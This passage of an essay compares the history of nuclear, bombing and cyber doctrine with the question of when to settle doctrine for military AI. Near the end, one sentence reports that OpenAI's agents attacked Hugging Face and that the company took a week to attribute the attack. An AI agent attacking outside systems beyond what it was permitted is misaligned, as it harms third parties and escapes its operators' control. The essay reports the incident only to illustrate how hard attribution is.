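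He was a professor at Yale, so he had written a theory rather than a doctrine. He saw no public sign that American commanders had begun to think about atomic war, and he feared they would repeat the navy's mistake with aircraft. Before Pearl Harbor, admirals had denied that planes were a grave threat to battleships, but they had not fitted the guns that might have made that true. Two years later, by the navy's estimate, its older battleships were at least 100 times as effective against aircraft at close range as they had been.

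The United States also tried early on to agree on atomic controls with the Soviet Union. On 14 June 1946 its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority control the facilities and materials needed to make atomic weapons. Violators would face punishment that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side seemed inclined to change its position over the next six months, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

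An earlier start would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files, dates his crash bomb programme to August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. In November 1946 Stalin approved a Soviet call for international inspection, after advisers and critics had pointed out that Moscow appeared to oppose any control. Decades later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Baruch's terms were also hard for Moscow to accept, because the United States would have kept its weapons until the controls were working. Kissinger and his co-authors wanted rivals to talk before a crisis, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union, as the weaker side, preferred to catch up first.

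The monopoly years also test the theory that a state will attack before a rival catches up. Brodie knew in 1946 that the American lead would be short, and some Americans later argued for a preventive war, but Presidents Truman and Eisenhower rejected it. In a 1959 passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2012), Brodie called it "somewhat bizarre" to choose a terrible course now because Americans might be too stupid to handle the problem later. In this case, a feared shift in power did not lead to an attack. However, the United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Europe.

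Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced the first famous nuclear doctrine on 12 January 1954. The United States would depend mainly on its capacity to retaliate at once, "by means and at places of our choosing". In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, Dulles (1954) explained why doctrine should be settled before buying forces. While basic policy was unclear, commanders had to prepare to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, on land, at sea and in the air, with old weapons and new, and American security efforts cost more than $50 billion a year. Once the president had decided what the forces were for, the Joint Chiefs could choose among weapons instead of buying some of everything.

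This is a good argument for early doctrine, but Dulles's doctrine soon ran into trouble. Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), written within two months of the speech, describes the admirals as explaining the doctrine away, Eisenhower as denying that it was new, and Dulles as insisting, though more modestly, that it was. A document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian shows that by December the National Security Council had a draft meant to replace the policy paper behind the doctrine. Rivals and allies had to interpret a public threat while American leaders disagreed about what it meant.

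### Kissinger's limited nuclear war and his retreat from it

Kissinger made his name by attacking massive retaliation. He told the Academy of Achievement that he began by debating nuclear strategy "in the way amateurs do", before a magazine article led to his appointment as director of a study group. That work produced a book. According to the page-by-page notes in *Extracts from "Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy"*, he argued that as the Soviet arsenal grew, an all-out war would ruin both countries, so an American president would threaten one only if national survival was at stake. Soviet leaders could therefore make a series of small gains, none worth a world war.

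He wanted a doctrine for using force in graduated amounts, including nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Small, mobile units would fight with low-yield weapons, and both sides would spare some targets, such as long-range bomber bases and towns above a certain size. He thought Washington could start by declaring what it meant by limited war, which would give Moscow a strong incentive to test whether the limits could hold.

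Kissinger also objected to waiting, for much the same reasons he gave about AI 64 years later. He argued that Americans had been able to delay until a threat was unambiguous, but that by then it might be too late. *The Prophet as Statesman*, Hardt's study of Kissinger's ideas and record in office, cites a 1956 article in which Kissinger blamed American "empiricism", the habit of putting off commitments until all the facts are in.

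Some facts were already available from Carte Blanche, a 1955 NATO exercise in which both sides used simulated tactical nuclear weapons over West Germany and neighbouring countries. Umpires reportedly estimated that about 1.7 million Germans would have died within days. One could conclude that a limited nuclear war would destroy the country it was meant to defend. Kissinger concluded that forces would be unable to use such weapons until they had a less destructive doctrine. The exercise could support either view, so more evidence of that kind might not have changed his mind.

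Critics quickly found weaknesses in Kissinger's argument. In a review, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau argued that a limited nuclear war would need large, thinly populated spaces and leaders on both sides who never failed in judgement or self-restraint (summarised in Gyamba, 2026). A Hoover Institution essay objects that Kissinger assumed everyone understands war in the same way.

By 1961 Kissinger had changed his position. He still thought the West might need nuclear weapons in a limited war, but he wanted it to rely much more on conventional forces. The Spectator (1961) highlighted two of his reasons. Military leaders, even within the same service, could not agree on how to use tactical nuclear weapons, and arms control talks had strengthened the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, which made people more reluctant to use any nuclear weapon. In *The Necessity for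 Choice*, quoted by Hardt, he admitted that no model of limited nuclear war "has ever won general agreement". Walton (1961) explains in *Realism and Thermonuclear Paranoia*, a review in the Harvard student newspaper, that Kissinger now wanted a retaliatory force that could survive an attack, combined with stronger local forces.

He reached this conclusion in about four years, without a nuclear war. Both of his reasons came from watching how officers and diplomats responded to the idea, rather than from learning anything new about the weapons themselves. A government could collect the same kind of evidence about AI doctrine in peacetime, which is encouraging for supporters of provisional doctrine.

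As a professor, Kissinger could change his position more easily than the US Army could change its deployments. The Army had begun sending tactical nuclear weapons to Europe before his book appeared, and it kept sending them after he changed his mind. The number in Europe peaked at about 7,300 in 1971. Units trained with them, and allied governments came to see them as proof of America's commitment, so removing them became a diplomatic problem as well as a military one.

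Kissinger's retreat from limited nuclear war was also uneven. Gyamba describes him as moving away from the idea once in office and joining a 2007 call for a world without nuclear weapons. But in January 1974, while Kissinger was both national security adviser and secretary of state, Nixon approved planning for limited nuclear strikes. Two months later the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, publicly called for options "other than suicide or surrender", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options* (2006). Officials returned to limited options because the threat of all-out nuclear war was still not credible.

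### What the Cuban crisis changed

President Kennedy ordered a review of basic security policy soon after taking office in 1961. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* explains that his officials adopted the term "flexible response" for answering a Soviet provocation without nuclear weapons at first. Time magazine observed that the United States had already relied on conventional forces in Korea, Lebanon and the Taiwan Strait while its doctrine still centred on nuclear strikes. NATO did not formally adopt flexible response until December 1967, because European governments worried that making conventional war easier to fight would also make it more likely.

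Even after doctrine had changed, Kennedy sometimes spoke in terms close to massive retaliation. When he revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 22 October 1962, he said that a missile launched from there at any country in the Americas would bring a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. His actions were more graduated, beginning with a naval blockade. A Soviet analyst who had studied only the published doctrine, or only the speech, would have struggled to predict what Kennedy would do next.

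The Cuban missile crisis gives the best evidence for settling some procedures early. The Pentagon sent Moscow a description of the signals American ships would use to tell submarines to surface, which included small practice depth charges. Soviet submarine captains later said they never received this information. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped such charges near the submarine B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Crew members' accounts differ on how close the captain came to using it. If the two navies had agreed on signals a year earlier, the captain would have been more likely to know what the explosions meant.

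Messages between the leaders were also slow during the Cuban missile crisis. Officials in Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters offering a way to end the crisis. The strategist Thomas Schelling and others had already suggested a direct link, which required neither side to give up a weapon or predict how the arms race would go. But the two governments did not agree to set up the hotline until June 1963, after the crisis had shown that they needed it.

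The agreements of 1972 came later still. By 1968 the Soviet Union had about as many strategic missiles as the United States, and two new systems threatened the balance. Missile defences might let an attacker ward off retaliation, and multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. Hardt finds that domestic pressure, more than any strategic plan, led American leaders to build both. MIRVs were relatively cheap at a time when Congress disliked military spending.

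In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, but they did not limit MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The United States had first tested MIRVs in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, so by 1972 a ban would have required it to give up a working system in which it had a lead. The Soviet Union then built its own, on larger missiles. In 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Officials knew what the technology could do before they deployed it, but they failed to decide in time whether to limit it.

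### Bombing theory before 1939

Air power is a better case for the critics of early doctrine. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in 1921 that fleets of bombers could win a war by destroying cities and breaking civilian morale, and that no defence could stop them. British and American airmen developed similar ideas. They had some combat evidence from small German raids on London in the First World War. In 1937 British planners multiplied the casualties per ton of bombs by the tonnage they expected Germany to drop, and predicted 600,000 dead in two months. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole Second World War.

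The theorists were wrong about their own bombers too. A British study of photographs in August 1941 found that only one in three crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. American planners believed heavily armed bombers could protect themselves in daylight, but on 14 October 1943 the American air force lost 60 of the 291 it sent to attack ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt. Long-range fighters made such raids sustainable a few months later, but the air force had neglected them before the war, partly because they had little role in its doctrine. Despite the bombing, German arms production kept rising until mid-1944.

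Bombing still contributed a great deal, especially once it was directed at fuel and railways. Brodie judged in 1946 that it had influenced the outcome against Germany mainly through its effects on the ground campaigns. The mistake was to claim that bombers could win quickly and alone. Air forces had based their case for independence from the army on that claim, so officers had reasons to defend it that were unrelated to the evidence.

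Waiting would not have been a good answer either, because a country with no bomber doctrine in 1939 would probably have had few bombers in 1942. The Royal Air Force could have avoided the error more easily by sending crews to find unfamiliar targets at night in 1936 and photographing the results, but it did little realistic testing of this kind.

The British air force did better with defence than with bombing. In February 1935 British engineers showed that they could detect an aircraft by reflected radio waves. The air force then practised using these detections to direct fighters, and by 1940 it had a defence system that Douhet had thought impossible. Its officers revised their defensive doctrine in time after peacetime tests, but they learned the faults of their bombing doctrine by losing crews.

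### Why armed forces change doctrine

Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen explain this British success differently. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen argues that armed forces, like other large organisations, dislike uncertainty and resist major change. They tend to favour attack because it lets them follow their own plans and requires larger, more independent forces. They change after a defeat, or when civilian leaders intervene because they fear a stronger enemy, often with help from an unorthodox officer. His main example is Thomas Inskip, the minister who in 1937 pushed the Royal Air Force to spend more on fighters when its leaders wanted bombers.

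In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen argues that scholars often overstate the importance of civilian intervention. He points out that British air officers had been working on air defence since the 1920s, and that some supported radar research from the start. He finds that major change in peacetime comes when respected senior officers form a new theory of how the next war will be won and create a path to promotion for younger officers who practise it, a process that can take a generation. The US Navy built its carrier force this way, reserving command of carriers for aviators.

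Posen and Rosen disagree about who starts the change, and therefore about what a government should do. If Posen is right, a minister who wants limits on AI should intervene directly and expect the services to prefer uses that help them attack. Rosen's account implies that orders from above will achieve little unless officers who understand AI can reach high rank. Hegseth's memo of January 2026 was the kind of civilian intervention Posen describes, although it pushed the forces to adopt AI faster. Danzig's call for more experts in senior posts is closer to Rosen's view. The two explanations can be combined, since Inskip could fund a defence system only because officers and scientists had already developed one.

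If Rosen is right that new doctrine depends on a new generation of officers, a country that waits for a war to reveal AI's effects will have the wrong people in charge when the war comes. Rosen also thinks wartime learning is hard because commanders need a new way to measure success before they can tell that their methods are failing. The British gained such a measure when they began to check bombing claims against photographs.

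### American cyber doctrine from 2009 to 2018

Cyber operations are the most recent case. In 2008 the Pentagon found malicious software on its classified networks, probably brought in on a memory stick. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, ordered the military to create US Cyber Command in June 2009, and it began work in 2010. American policy was restrained at first. In 2012 President Obama signed a secret directive that generally required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. In public, officials relied heavily on deterrence, an idea from the nuclear age.

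Rivals mostly kept their intrusions below the level the United States would treat as an armed attack. Iranian hackers disrupted American banks, North Korea attacked Sony Pictures, and China stole the personnel records of more than 21 million people. Russian intelligence took emails from the Democratic Party in 2016. General Paul Nakasone, who was about to take over Cyber Command, told senators in March 2018 that adversaries did not fear the United States.

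In 2018 the Pentagon changed course and adopted a policy of "defend forward", which meant disrupting hostile activity at its source, including inside rivals' networks and in peacetime. The White House also made it easier for commanders to get approval for such operations. On the day of the midterm elections that November, Cyber Command reportedly cut the internet access of a Russian group that spread disinformation.

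In this case doctrine clearly followed eight years of evidence about how rivals behaved. The delay did harm, but it did not lead to a war. The restrained policy was easy to replace because most of it was internal and no allied government had built its own forces around it. If officials had adopted a policy in 2010 of attacking rivals' networks, they would have known much less about how those rivals would react.

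Nobody can say with confidence whether the new doctrine works. In December 2020 a security company discovered that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had been inside American government networks for months through software made by SolarWinds. Critics can say that Russia was not deterred, and supporters can reply that there would have been more intrusions without defend forward. Because the operations and many of the intrusions are secret, years of use have not produced an agreed verdict. The same is likely to be true of AI in cyber operations.

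### How far AI resembles these cases

The first big difference between AI and nuclear weapons is the role of private companies. Governments built the bomb and controlled the material for it, so a president could usually keep a promise about nuclear weapons. Washington has much less control over the companies that train AI models, as Allison conceded. Cyber operations are more similar to AI, because private firms own most of the networks and often discover the attacks.

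AI also changes faster than the facts behind nuclear deterrence. Strategists revised their ideas about tactical weapons and missile defences many times, but one bomb could still destroy a city. Brodie's theory lasted because he built it on that fact, while Kissinger's depended on details such as how units would move and which targets they would spare. Some facts about AI may be equally durable, such as that software is easy to copy and that outsiders have trouble seeing what it will do. A doctrine built on such facts should outlast one that depends on what the latest models can do.

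Attribution is also harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. Brodie thought it almost preposterous that a country might not know who had bombed it, but OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A threat of retaliation is weaker, and more dangerous to carry out, when the victim may blame the wrong country.

Hiroshima gave every government the same evidence on the same day, and AI has had no comparable demonstration. Experts disagree about the lessons of the break-in at Hugging Face and the bombing of Iran. Waiting for an AI Hiroshima may not settle doctrine, because a shocking event may persuade governments that a technology matters without showing them what to do about it. Hiroshima itself produced little agreement. Brodie describes scientists who concluded that only world government could help, and a navy that prepared to test atomic bombs on 97 ships.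 He thought the tests would distract from the larger question of what fleets were for. According to the notes on Kissinger's book, Soviet propaganda played down the bomb's importance while the state rushed to build one.

The most serious problem with the nuclear precedent is that historians have studied only a Cold War that did not end in nuclear war. That outcome is weak evidence that the doctrine was good, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose good doctrine carries a 1% risk of nuclear war each year and bad doctrine a 3% risk. Over 45 years, the chance of avoiding war is 0.99<sup>45</sup>, or about 64%, with good doctrine and 0.97<sup>45</sup>, or about 25%, with bad doctrine. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance that the doctrine was good at 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.25), or about 72%, after learning that the world avoided nuclear war. That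 leaves about a 28% chance that the doctrine was bad and the world was lucky.

There was also only one Cold War, so nobody can compare it with a rivalry in which governments settled their doctrine sooner. This is less of a problem for bombing and cyber doctrine, because those cases include failures that people survived and studied.

Close calls are more useful than the final outcome for judging doctrine, because there are more of them and they show what nearly went wrong. The 1962 incident involving the Soviet submarine B-59 and the false missile alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 both support agreeing early on signals and giving people time to check warnings. But it can take years to learn these lessons. American officials found out that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo only decades after the Cuban missile crisis.
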